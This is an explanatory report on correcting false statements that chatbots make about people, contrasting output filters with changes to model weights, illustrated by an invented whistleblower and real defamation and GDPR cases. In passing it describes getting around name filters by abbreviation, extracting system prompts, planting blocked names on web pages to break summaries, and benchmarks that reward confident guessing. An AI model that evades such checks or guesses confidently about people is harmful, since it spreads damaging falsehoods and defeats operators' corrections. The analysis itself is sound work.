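# Suppressing Outputs Versus Repairing Beliefs in Deployed Language Models

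## Why a model states a falsehood, and where it can be corrected

A large language model produces text one fragment at a time by computing which fragment is likely to come next. Companies deploy these models as chatbots, search assistants and customer-service agents, and the models sometimes state false things about people, companies or events. In 2025, journalists from 22 public service media organizations graded four AI assistants' answers about the news. According to the German broadcaster DW, which took part, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) found major accuracy issues in 20%, including invented details and outdated information.

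An operator who learns that a model has stated a falsehood can suppress the output or repair the model. Suppression keeps the false claim out of the output but leaves whatever produces it in the model. Repair changes the model so that it holds and uses the true claim instead. Asking the original question again may not reveal which was done, because the false statement is gone in both cases.

This section uses an invented case as its example throughout. Nora Veldt worked in the procurement office of a port authority and reported colleagues for taking bribes, several of whom went to prison. When asked who she is, a chatbot answers that she is a former port official convicted of bribery. That answer is the target falsehood, meaning the specific false claim that someone wants the model to stop making. Real people have complained of statements much like this one.

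### From the weights to the screen

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the model uses them to produce an answer. The model converts each token of the question (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. Many layers then transform these lists in sequence and move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Finally, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, the software picks a likely one, and the process repeats with that token added. Because the software usually picks partly by chance, the same question can produce different answers.

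The weights get their values in two phases. In pretraining, developers feed the model the beginnings of passages and adjust the weights so that the real continuation becomes more probable. The model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state without any documents in front of it, is a by-product of this training. Developers then train the model further on example answers and on ratings of competing answers. This later training removes some errors, including common misconceptions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that it can also encourage guessing, because most tests developers use to judge their models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than an admission of ignorance.

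When a user asks a deployed chatbot a question, the operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, go in ahead of the user's words. A search tool may fetch documents and place them beside the question. A filter may check the model's answer before the user sees it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the route from typed question to displayed answer into nine layers. Outsiders cannot observe some of these layers at all, including the exact version of the weights a chatbot is running.

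### What counts as a belief

A belief here means a claim that the model acts on consistently across questions, tasks and challenges. The word implies nothing about consciousness. If the chatbot believes that Veldt was convicted, it will say so when asked about her, put her on a list of convicted officials, advise an employer against hiring her, and keep to the claim when a user objects. A model that calls her a convict or a whistleblower depending on how the question is worded has no settled belief about her, though it can still harm her.

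Herrmann and Levinstein instead require an internal representation that is accurate on well-settled facts, coherent under rewording and negation, uniform across subjects, and used when the model produces text. They look inside the model because they doubt that behavior alone can reveal stable beliefs. The behavioral definition is weaker, but a complainant with no access to the weights can test it.

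Researchers usually look inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while it processes a sentence. They run many sentences known to be true or false through the model, record the activations, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe can then score how closely the activations for "Nora Veldt was convicted of bribery" resemble those of the true sentences.

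A probe can score well without reliably detecting truth. Herrmann and Levinstein revisited a probe trained on sentences without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. Results also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative sentences were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on, but from the fourth to the tenth they got nearly all negated sentences wrong, and they generalized well only in the middle layers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reasonably concludes from such results that if every attempted probe fails, this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent, while a successful probe shows only that the activations carry something correlated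 with truth. A successful probe also doesn't establish that the model uses the information when it writes an answer.

### Where the falsehood comes from

The claim about Veldt may have come straight from the training text. Large collections of text contain errors, and models reproduce them, which Kalai and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out". One garbled report, copied across a dozen websites, might be enough. The false version does not have to be common. According to the review of causes in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a false continuation can become more probable than the true one when the true fact is rare or worded inconsistently.

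The model may also have made the claim up because it had little to go on. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a 2024-era Chinese model, for the first author's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts brought three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation is statistical. No pattern links a person to a birthday, so a model can only have seen the fact or not. Call the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once, with an answer, the singleton rate, *sr*. For facts of this arbitrary kind, the error rate of a pretrained model satisfies, with probability of at least 99%,

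error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

*E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to responses it rates above a set threshold and their actual share of the training distribution. The middle terms become small when there are many examples and many possible wrong answers. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a well-calibrated model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The bound applies to models before their later training, and a model that always answers "I don't know" avoids these errors but is no longer well calibrated.

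Veldt is probably worse off than someone with an obscure birthday. Many of the people named in reports about bribery are the accused, so here the model has a pattern to follow, and that pattern leads it to guess wrong.

A model can give a false answer even when the true one is stored in its weights. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, found that models often answer wrongly despite having the required knowledge. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this happens on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original article up to the point where the fact appears, and as known only if the model also answered ordinary questions about it, in two wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the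 leading models at the time, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. For rarer facts, recall dropped more than storage did. Gemini 3 Pro's storage fell from 99.5% on the most visited pages to 94.5% on the least visited, while its recall of the stored facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. These facts all came from Wikipedia, though, and a model may have stored nothing usable about an official known only from a local newspaper.

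Finally, the error may lie in the documents that the search tool fetched, or in how the model combined them. A fetched page may be wrong, or accurate but about somebody else. *AmbigDocs* (2024) tests models on documents about different entities that share a name, and identifies the "merged answer", which combines facts about them without saying which entity each fact describes, as the most problematic. Models can also make this kind of mistake without search. For *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), researchers collected 500 ambiguous names, each shared by an average of 4.6 Wikipedia entities, and had models write biographies. These combined true claims about different namesakes into descriptions of people who do not exist. If another N. Veldt once went to prison for fraud, the chatbot could attribute that conviction to the wrong woman without relying on a false source.

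What an operator can correct depends on where the falsehood came from. If the model learned it from training text, the weights hold something the operator can try to overwrite. If the model made it up, there may be no stored claim behind it. The model produced "convicted" because the question called for a continuation, and it might produce "acquitted" on the next run. The operator then has nothing to erase and has to supply the missing fact or get the model to report that it lacks that fact. If a document in the model's context caused the error, the weights may contain no mistake about Veldt.

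### Telling the origins apart

Five simple tests help. Each works best in a fresh conversation with memory switched off, and with an open question ("What is Nora Veldt known for?"), because a model can get a yes-or-no question right half the time by guessing.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question 15 times or more | The offense, court and year keep changing | Made up |
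| | The same account every time | Learned, or supplied by documents or the system prompt |
| Reword it about ten ways | Some wordings bring the true account | The true claim is in the weights but hard to reach |
| | None does | The true claim is absent or out of reach |
| | The model admits ignorance once told that it may | Made up |
| Ask in other languages | True in one language, false in another | The true claim is stored but does not carry over |
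| Switch search off and on | False only with search on | Retrieved documents |
| | False only with search off | The weights |
| Compare the app with the bare model | False only in the bare model | The app is suppressing the claim |
| | False only in the app | System prompt, documents or memory |

Repetition is the weakest of these as evidence that a claim is true, and only moderate evidence of where it came from. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question and found many errors that were the same every time. These errors were no rarer in larger models of the same family. A standard detector, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied but between 0.36 and 0.54 on constant ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Tan and colleagues suspect widespread misconceptions in the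 training data but did not test for them, so a constant answer about Veldt could still be a stable guess. Asking an unrelated model also helps. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B constantly gave the same wrong answer, Llama3.1-70B constantly gave that answer on only 9.6%. If two unrelated models both generate the claim that Veldt was convicted, a shared written source becomes more likely.

The rewording test comes from *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), which counts knowledge as accessible if any rewording that adds no hint produces the correct answer. On two fairly small models, 62% of wrong answers became correct under at least one variation, and 36% stayed wrong under all of them. When one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", only 4% stayed wrong and confident throughout, and most of the difference became admissions of uncertainty.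 About ten rewordings gave stable labels, but the labels depend on the prompts tried, and another wording could always produce the right answer. The test is also generous, because a typical recoverable question was answered correctly under only 13–17% of the rewordings. This may be why Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording when they compared average performance between two styles of phrasing. It is better to record how often the true account of Veldt appears than whether it ever does. The results from Calderon and colleagues also support asking in reverse ("Who reported the bribery at the port authority?"), because most of the models they tested recalled facts less well in that direction.

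A model's answers differ between languages for reasons that have little to do with any one falsehood. Models often recall a fact in the language associated with it but fail to transfer it to others, according to *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025). *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) covers 30 models in six languages and reports noticeable variation between languages even among the larger models. Some of the apparent disagreement is chance. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) found that answers vary more from run to run in languages with less training text, so a single answer per language is almost useless. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) uses ten samples at each of two randomness settings, with varied wordings, and compares the whole spread of answers.

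It can be hard to make sure that search is off. Wang and colleagues could not disable it in Gemini's app, so they had to ask the model not to use it. If a false claim persists with search on and off, its source is still unclear, because the fetched pages may repeat an error that is also in the weights. Reading those pages is more informative than asking the model more questions.

To compare the app with the bare model, a tester sends the same question to the app and through the developer's programming interface (API), which by default adds no hidden chat instructions or search. This is the most informative of the five tests for judging whether a complaint has led to suppression or repair, but also the easiest to get wrong. Across seven systems from three companies, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points lower in the app, and repeated answers agreed less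 often (94.8% against 96.9%). Adding approximate copies of the hidden system prompts did not close the accuracy gap. Differences can be far larger in single cases. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that one version of the Grok model consistently rated a pseudo-scientific claim at 75 through the API while the web version mostly gave it zero, although the two had roughly agreed in an earlier round. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies also update models without notice, so a model can change while its name stays the same. If the bare model states that Veldt was convicted and the app does not, a filter or an instruction is the likely reason, but a different set of weights could produce the same result. Running both many times on the same day reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it.

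### Where each remedy acts

An operator's last chance to intervene is after the model has written its answer. An output filter is software outside the model that checks the answer and can block or replace it. The crudest kind, a blocklist, matches listed words, such as Veldt's name. The model still produces the sentence, but the user no longer sees it.

One step earlier, the operator can change what the model reads. Retrieval grounding fetches documents when a user asks a question and has the model answer from them, so the model reads an accurate report of the port authority case along with the question. This doesn't change the weights, so whatever they encode about Veldt can resurface when the search finds nothing.

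The remaining remedies change the weights. Further training on example answers can teach refusal, where the model declines to discuss Veldt, or abstention, where it says that it does not know. Refusal leaves a learned falsehood in place. So does abstention if the model has absorbed the false report, but if the model was only guessing, "I don't know" is the accurate answer. Knowledge editing aims to change a single fact without retraining the whole model. Synthetic document finetuning resembles pretraining and uses many machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true, here that Veldt exposed the bribery. Unlearning trains a model to behave as if it had never seen certain data, but it does not teach the true account. Only knowledge editing and synthetic document finetuning aim to give the model a true belief about Veldt, and either can fall short by changing the answer to one question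 and little else.

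## Blocking the output after a complaint

An operator who receives Nora Veldt's complaint can usually block the false sentence within hours, without changing the model. Software can check the answer for listed words as it appears on the screen, or a second model can score the finished answer. The operator can also add a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot not to make the claim.

### Matching words as the text appears

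Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still generating it, and a string filter checks the text before it reaches the screen. Each time the model produces a token, the filter adds it to the text so far and searches the end of that text for any entry on its list. It searches the joined text because "Nora Veldt" may arrive as "Nora", "Vel" and "dt", none of which matches alone. Before comparing, the filter typically converts everything to lower case and removes accents and extra spaces. When it finds a match, the software stops the answer and shows an error or a stock sentence. A carefully designed filter also holds back the last few characters until they can no longer be the start of a listed name, so that the user doesn't see "Nora Vel" before the error.

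The search takes almost no time, even with thousands of entries, and the same text always gives the same result. Deciding what to list is harder. Listing Veldt's name alone blocks every statement that names her, including the true one that she reported the bribery, and every statement that names anyone else called Veldt. An entry that requires her name within a few words of "convicted" is narrower, but it lets through "Veldt went to prison for taking bribes" and blocks "Veldt's evidence got several colleagues convicted". Neither entry catches a misspelling of her name, its spelling in another alphabet or a description that leaves it out. A user who wants to get around the filter can ask the model to write "N.V." instead.

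### Scoring the finished answer

An output classifier is a model that reads the question and answer together and scores how likely the answer is to make a particular claim. To build one for Veldt, an operator collects answers that call her a convict in many wordings, adds similar answers that do not, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. It is quicker to describe the claim to a general language model and have it score the answers. The operator then picks a threshold, and the software replaces any answer that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more false answers but also blocks more harmless ones.

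A classifier can recognize the claim in new wordings and other languages, and it can connect "she went to prison for it" with a question about Veldt. It needs most of the answer before it can do this, so the operator must either make every user wait or show the text and withdraw it if the score is too high. A classifier also has no independent way to check the facts, so one trained to flag accusations of crime in general will score a true report of a conviction much like a false one. The operator therefore has to specify the exact claim.

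For Veldt, the results should look roughly like this:

| Chatbot's output | "Veldt" on the list | "Veldt" near "convicted" | Classifier for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nora Veldt was convicted of bribery." | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| "Veldt went to prison for taking bribes." | Blocks | Misses | Probably blocks |
| "Nora Veldt reported the bribery." | Blocks wrongly | Passes | Passes |
| "Nora Veldt was never convicted of anything." | Blocks wrongly | Blocks wrongly | Probably passes |
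| "The official who reported the bribes was jailed for taking them." | Misses | Misses | Blocks if the question named her |
| "I would advise against hiring Nora Veldt." | Blocks | Misses | Probably misses |

The last row matters most to Veldt. If the model still treats her as a convict, it can advise an employer against hiring her without stating the accusation, so a classifier that checks for the accusation won't flag the advice.

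### Telling the model to avoid the claim

The operator can instead add a line to the system prompt, such as "Do not state or imply that Nora Veldt committed a crime." The model processes this line along with the user's message, which makes continuations that lead to the accusation less probable. Because the line changes what the model writes, it can cover rewordings, other languages and perhaps even the hiring advice. But no software checks the result, and the accusation can still appear, especially in a long conversation or when a user argues with the chatbot. The line also works only in apps whose system prompt contains it.

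Such an instruction has two drawbacks that an output filter does not. It places an accusation beside Veldt's name in every conversation, and users sometimes get chatbots to reveal their system prompts. It also lengthens the prompt, so a thousand complaints at 30 tokens each would add 30,000 tokens to every conversation. The operator can avoid this by inserting the line only when a message contains "Veldt", but the remedy then fails whenever the name is missing or misspelled. If the line also explains what Veldt did, the remedy starts to resemble retrieval grounding, because the operator is supplying the true account along with the ban.

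### How many harmless messages a classifier blocks

Suppose one message in a million carries the falsehood about Veldt, and a classifier catches every such message but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it blocks the one that carries the falsehood and about 1,000 harmless ones (0.001 × 999,999), so about 99.9% of the messages it blocks are harmless.

In general, the share of blocks that are correct is

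*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of messages that contain the falsehood, *r* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. If *p* is one in a million, *f* must be no more than about one in a million for half of the blocks to be correct. False flags also accumulate as classifiers are added. If an operator ran 500 classifiers, one for each complaint, and each independently flagged a random 0.1% of harmless messages, together they would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, of all harmless messages.

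The classifier blocks far fewer harmless messages if it runs only on messages that mention Veldt. Suppose ten messages in a million mention her, and one of the ten carries the falsehood. A blocklist with her name stops all ten, nine of them harmless. A classifier that checks only those ten, with the same 0.1% error rate, blocks an average of 0.009 harmless messages for each false one it catches. That error rate is probably too optimistic, because true statements about Veldt and the bribery look a lot like the false one. But even at 10%, the operator blocks about one harmless message per catch instead of 1,000. Every version of the claim without her name still gets through. This is usually a good tradeoff for a complaint about a named person. The method may not be available for a false claim about, say, a medical dose, where there is no rare word to search for.

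### The blocked names in ChatGPT

Brian Hood's case is very similar to Veldt's. In 2005, as chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, he discovered and reported that the company was bribing foreign officials. *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands, 2023) reported that in 2023 ChatGPT falsely said Hood had pleaded guilty to bribery and gone to prison. Hood, by then the mayor of an Australian shire, told The Courier, a local newspaper, that the answers ran to five or six paragraphs and mixed correct names, dates and places with an invented 30 months in jail.

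Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice of his concerns. By Hood's account, the company first ignored it and then pointed to a small disclaimer about accuracy on its website. Hood also took the story to the press. OpenAI then changed the newer version of ChatGPT so that it described his role correctly, and made the older version return an error when users asked about his past. OpenAI has not made public how it corrected the newer version, so it is unclear whether the correction was a repair.

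Accounts of how the dispute ended differ somewhat. Hood told The Courier that he dropped the case largely because of the cost of a trial, and that OpenAI's changes had reduced the damages he could expect. *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) reported a settlement, and Hood's lawyer confirmed that OpenAI had agreed to remove the incorrect content. Both accounts could be true, since a claimant who cannot afford a trial has good reason to settle.

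At the end of November 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error when it was about to produce certain names. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) lists six: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, Guido Scorza and David Mayer. It also notes that the problem affected only the consumer apps, not OpenAI's API. That difference strongly suggests that the block was in the app's software and not in the model's weights. It also means that other companies building products on the API received the model without the block, so if the model still made a false claim about one of these people, those companies' users could read it.

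OpenAI confirmed very little of this. It said at the time that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, but did not explain how the tool worked. Reporters inferred that OpenAI had hard-coded a list of names, and that complaints had put most of them there, because the answers stopped so abruptly and several of the people had complained about false statements. One of them was Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment in 2023. The AI Incident Database's entry on the episode, *Incident 855*, therefore describes the filters only as "reportedly" the cause. The inference is weakest for Mayer and strongest for Hood, because Hood had already described an error message in the older version.

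David Mayer's name also shows how namesakes can be affected. The database excerpts a New York Times report about a theater professor of that name in Manchester, England. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used his name, and the coincidence troubled the professor in the last years of his life. He had died by the time ChatGPT failed to produce the name. Whether or not the watch list was connected to the filter, both are flawed because a name does not identify a single person. Anyone called David Faber who asked ChatGPT to draft a cover letter could have run into the same error. The database also lists deliberate abuse as a risk. Someone could, for example, put a blocked name on a web page so that a chatbot summarizing the page breaks off.

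By late 2024, the filter also stopped the app from naming Hood when a user asked who had exposed the bribery at Note Printing Australia, even if the model had the right answer.

### Europe's duty of accuracy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. It also gives people the right to demand a correction. Two complaints from noyb, an Austrian organization that brings data protection cases, concern whether blocking an output meets these duties.

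noyb filed one of them in Austria in April 2024 for an unnamed public figure. He was noyb's founder Max Schrems, as he confirmed to Fortune (2024). ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for him. noyb says that OpenAI refused to correct it on the grounds that this was technically impossible, and, according to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the company offered to filter or block the data on certain prompts instead. OpenAI's offer, as noyb reports it, is suppression in the plainest sense.

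"Impossible" was too strong even then, because researchers had already published knowledge-editing methods. But if ChatGPT was only guessing at the date, like the model that Kalai and colleagues asked for a birthday, OpenAI had no incorrect record to correct.

The complaint has moved slowly. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and the case was still pending a year and seven months after it was filed.

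The other complaint concerns a much worse falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed with Norway's data protection authority, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The story of the crimes was false, and no one has ever accused him of any crime. But the answer gave his real home town and the right number of sons, and the age gap between the two supposed victims was close to the real one. Such details make an invented story easier to believe and to connect with the right man. They may also matter in law. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether an invented statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional.

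noyb asked the authority for both suppression and repair. It wanted OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. In the meantime, it wanted a temporary limit on the processing of his data. It also suggested a fine. A block could serve as the temporary measure, but it would not satisfy the request for a model that gets Holmen right.

ChatGPT stopped repeating the story once it began searching the web for people's names, but noyb told AFP that the false information was still in the system (Dawn, 2025). This is uncertain, because noyb's complaint shows only that the original conversation still existed. The weights may contain no story about Holmen, only a tendency to invent one, which deleting data would not remove.

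Ireland's commission has since taken over this case too. noyb's case page still listed it as pending around November 2026, a year and eight months after the filing. Italy has fined OpenAI, but according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority has published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. Neither of noyb's complaints has yet produced a ruling on whether blocking an inaccurate statement counts as correcting it.

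### The Munich injunction

A German court reached a decision much sooner, under a different law. In January 2026 Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, told users that a Munich publishing house ran subscription traps and was known for dubious business practices. The summaries linked the publisher to firms with which it had no connection. None of the pages Google cited made that link, and the first source listed, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher. *AmbigDocs* warns of this kind of merged answer, though its concern is two people rather than two businesses.

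The publisher and a subsidiary complained on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form. On February 10, after they had used the form, a search still produced a similar summary. The summary later changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. Google argued that the case was over because machine learning had revised the summary and the old text no longer appeared.

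The court disagreed. On May 28, 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court, prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (case 26 O 869/26). Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty, and by its own account it could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the statements again. It was not enough for the judges that the claims no longer appeared. That is a sensible standard for any system whose answers vary from run to run, including a chatbot whose operator reports that it no longer calls Veldt a convict.

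The court also held Google directly responsible for the summaries. German courts have generally held search engines responsible for other people's pages only after someone has reported an obvious violation. In the translation by PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, the court called the summaries "its own content attributable to it" because they used their own wording and structure and contained claims found on none of the linked pages. The victims could not sue the owners of those pages, because the owners had never made the claims. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the theory of liability unusual, though the falsehood itself was ordinary.

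The judges thought that Google could compare a summary with the pages behind it, and they noted that it had not done so even after the complaint. Software that made this comparison would flag any claim the sources did not support, including the invented link between the publisher and the other firms, without needing a list of known falsehoods. It would miss errors that were already in the sources, and at Google's volume even a small rate of false alarms would affect many summaries.

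The injunction forbids certain statements but does not prescribe how to prevent them, so a filter that always worked would comply, as would a repaired model. The court refused to ban a claim about selling subscriptions in a dubious way, because neither summary stated it and a reader could at most infer it. It also allowed a claim that the publisher worked with a debt collector, because the publisher had not shown it to be untrue.

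Google said on June 12 that it would appeal (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). It said the case was about "specific and narrow errors". The injunction is preliminary, and no decision on the appeal has been reported.

### Starbuck v. Google

In the United States, a complaint can also change what a court will assume the operator knew. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google for $15 million in Delaware in October 2025. The lawsuit lists 22 outputs from August to October of that year in which Google's AI products falsely linked him to sexual assaults, a criminal record and a shooting, among other things. Google does not contend that any of these accusations is true.

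Starbuck had been complaining for almost two years. In December 2023 he publicly told Google that its chatbot Bard was tying him to a white supremacist, which was also false, and an employee contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 outputs came after that. According to PPC Land (2025), a Google spokesperson said when he sued that the issues mostly concerned Bard errors "that we addressed in 2023", which does not fit the dates in the complaint well.

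If Starbuck's account is right, a classifier trained on the 2023 falsehood would have missed nearly everything in the 2025 list, because the accusations kept changing. Blocking his name would have stopped them, but it would also have blocked every true statement about a man who is active in public life. When a model keeps generating new false stories about someone, filters aimed at single claims are unlikely to be enough.

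On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the lawsuit in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The ruling does not decide whether Google is liable, because at this stage a Delaware court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks only whether he could possibly win. Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The judge considered it possible that the letters had reached those people and that they had failed to act. Google objected that Starbuck had not explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but it cited no case that required him to. The parties can now demand documents and testimony from each other, which may show what Google did after each complaint.

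In an earlier case, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the journalist believed the claim (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination*, 2025). According to Adams, Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false. Starbuck, by contrast, says that he told Google repeatedly. An operator who does nothing about a specific complaint is therefore in a weaker position than one who never heard of the problem, and a block is the quickest way to respond.

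### The case for blocking

Speed is the main argument for a block. Adding a name to a list takes minutes, while changing the weights requires new training or editing, followed by tests for unintended changes. For a person like Holmen, another month of being accused of murder does far more harm than an error message. His representatives asked for a temporary measure as well as a lasting one, and a block was probably the only measure that could have taken effect the same day.

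Blocks are also easy to undo. OpenAI lifted its block on the name "David Mayer" within days of the first reports. Deleting a list entry restores the previous behavior exactly, which is much harder to guarantee after retraining.

An operator can also audit a block. Each entry can include a date, a reason and the name of the person who approved it, and the software can record every time it acts. Such records would have been useful in Starbuck's case. His figure for how many people received falsehoods about him, 2,843,917, comes from Google's own chatbot, and a language model can easily invent such a number. Google argued that the figure was unreliable, and the judge let it stand only because the case is at an early stage. A log would provide an actual count of the times the block acted, from the day it began.

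ChatGPT's users got none of these benefits of an audit, because OpenAI did not publish its list of blocked names and users had to find them by trial and error. They saw only a generic error message, with no indication that a filter had caused it. An operator that blocks an output can also lose evidence of the model's errors, unless someone keeps testing the model without the block.

In Veldt's case, the operator could reasonably start with a classifier that runs whenever her name appears, in both the API and the app, and a notice telling users that the operator has withheld a disputed statement. The block should have an expiry date, so that someone has to check whether the model still makes the claim before renewing it.

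## Training the model to decline or to say it does not know

Further training can make the model less likely to write the accusation, whereas an output filter acts only after the model has written it. When a user asks who Nora Veldt is, a model trained this way might refuse ("I can't discuss criminal allegations about private individuals") or abstain ("I don't have reliable information about Nora Veldt").

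A refusal to discuss Veldt states a rule that applies whatever the model has stored about her. An abstention is a claim about what the model knows, so it can be false, which affects whether declining is honest. If a search tool gives the model an accurate report of the port authority case, a model that abstained for lack of information should now answer, while one that refuses to discuss her should still refuse. The user doesn't learn from either reply that Veldt exposed the bribery, and an employer who reads that the chatbot can't discuss allegations about her may well conclude that there are some.

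### Examples, preferences and rewards

To teach refusal, developers write requests that fall under the rule, pair each with a reply that politely declines, and adjust the weights to make that reply more probable. They also need similar requests that the rule does not cover, such as a request to summarize a published court judgment, paired with normal answers. Otherwise the model may learn to decline anything that mentions a crime.

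Abstention is harder to teach because the right examples depend on what the particular model knows. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a common method, R-tuning, which finds the questions the model gets wrong and trains it to answer them with "I don't know". For *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. Under this rule, a question about Veldt would have kept the true account as its label if even one of the answers had given it.

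Preference training works from several answers to the same question and makes the preferred one more probable. *TIAR* (2026) describes versions in which the model learns to pick "I don't know" from such a set. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and software scores them. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The training then compares each answer with the others to the same question:

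advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. Suppose the model answers the question about Veldt eight times, calling her a convict six times and abstaining twice. The average reward is −0.75, so each abstention gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each accusation about −0.6. If the reward separated only right from wrong, all eight answers would score −1 and the training would not make the accusation less probable. When a group also contains correct answers, abstention becomes more probable only if wrong answers outnumber right ones, since otherwise the average is not below zero. The training therefore favors answering when the model is right more often than wrong, and abstaining otherwise.

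### Why models guess

Developers need this special training partly because their usual tests don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues calculate what a penalty would change. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is correct. With 1 point for a correct answer and no penalty, answering has an expected score of *p* and abstaining has 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the expected score for answering becomes

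*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 points above 90%. For a claim that someone is a criminal, a threshold of 99% seems reasonable, and the penalty would then be 99 points.

Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the confidence threshold in each question, so that a model can adjust to it. They also want penalties for wrong answers added to the popular tests that developers already compete on. Of the ten tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower under its rubric than an answer with invented facts.

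The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, according to figures that Kalai and colleagues give. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Per 100 questions, their scores would be:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays above | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
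|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% confidence | 24 | 22 |
| 1 point | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 9 points | 90% | −651 | −212 |

The older model scores higher only when errors are not penalized. With either penalty, a model that always abstained would outscore both. These scores are a little unfair, since a model told about the penalty could have abstained more.

Human ratings can encourage guessing too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined a reward model, which predicts how people will rate an answer and supplies the score in some kinds of training. The model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human raters also gave hedged answers lower ratings.

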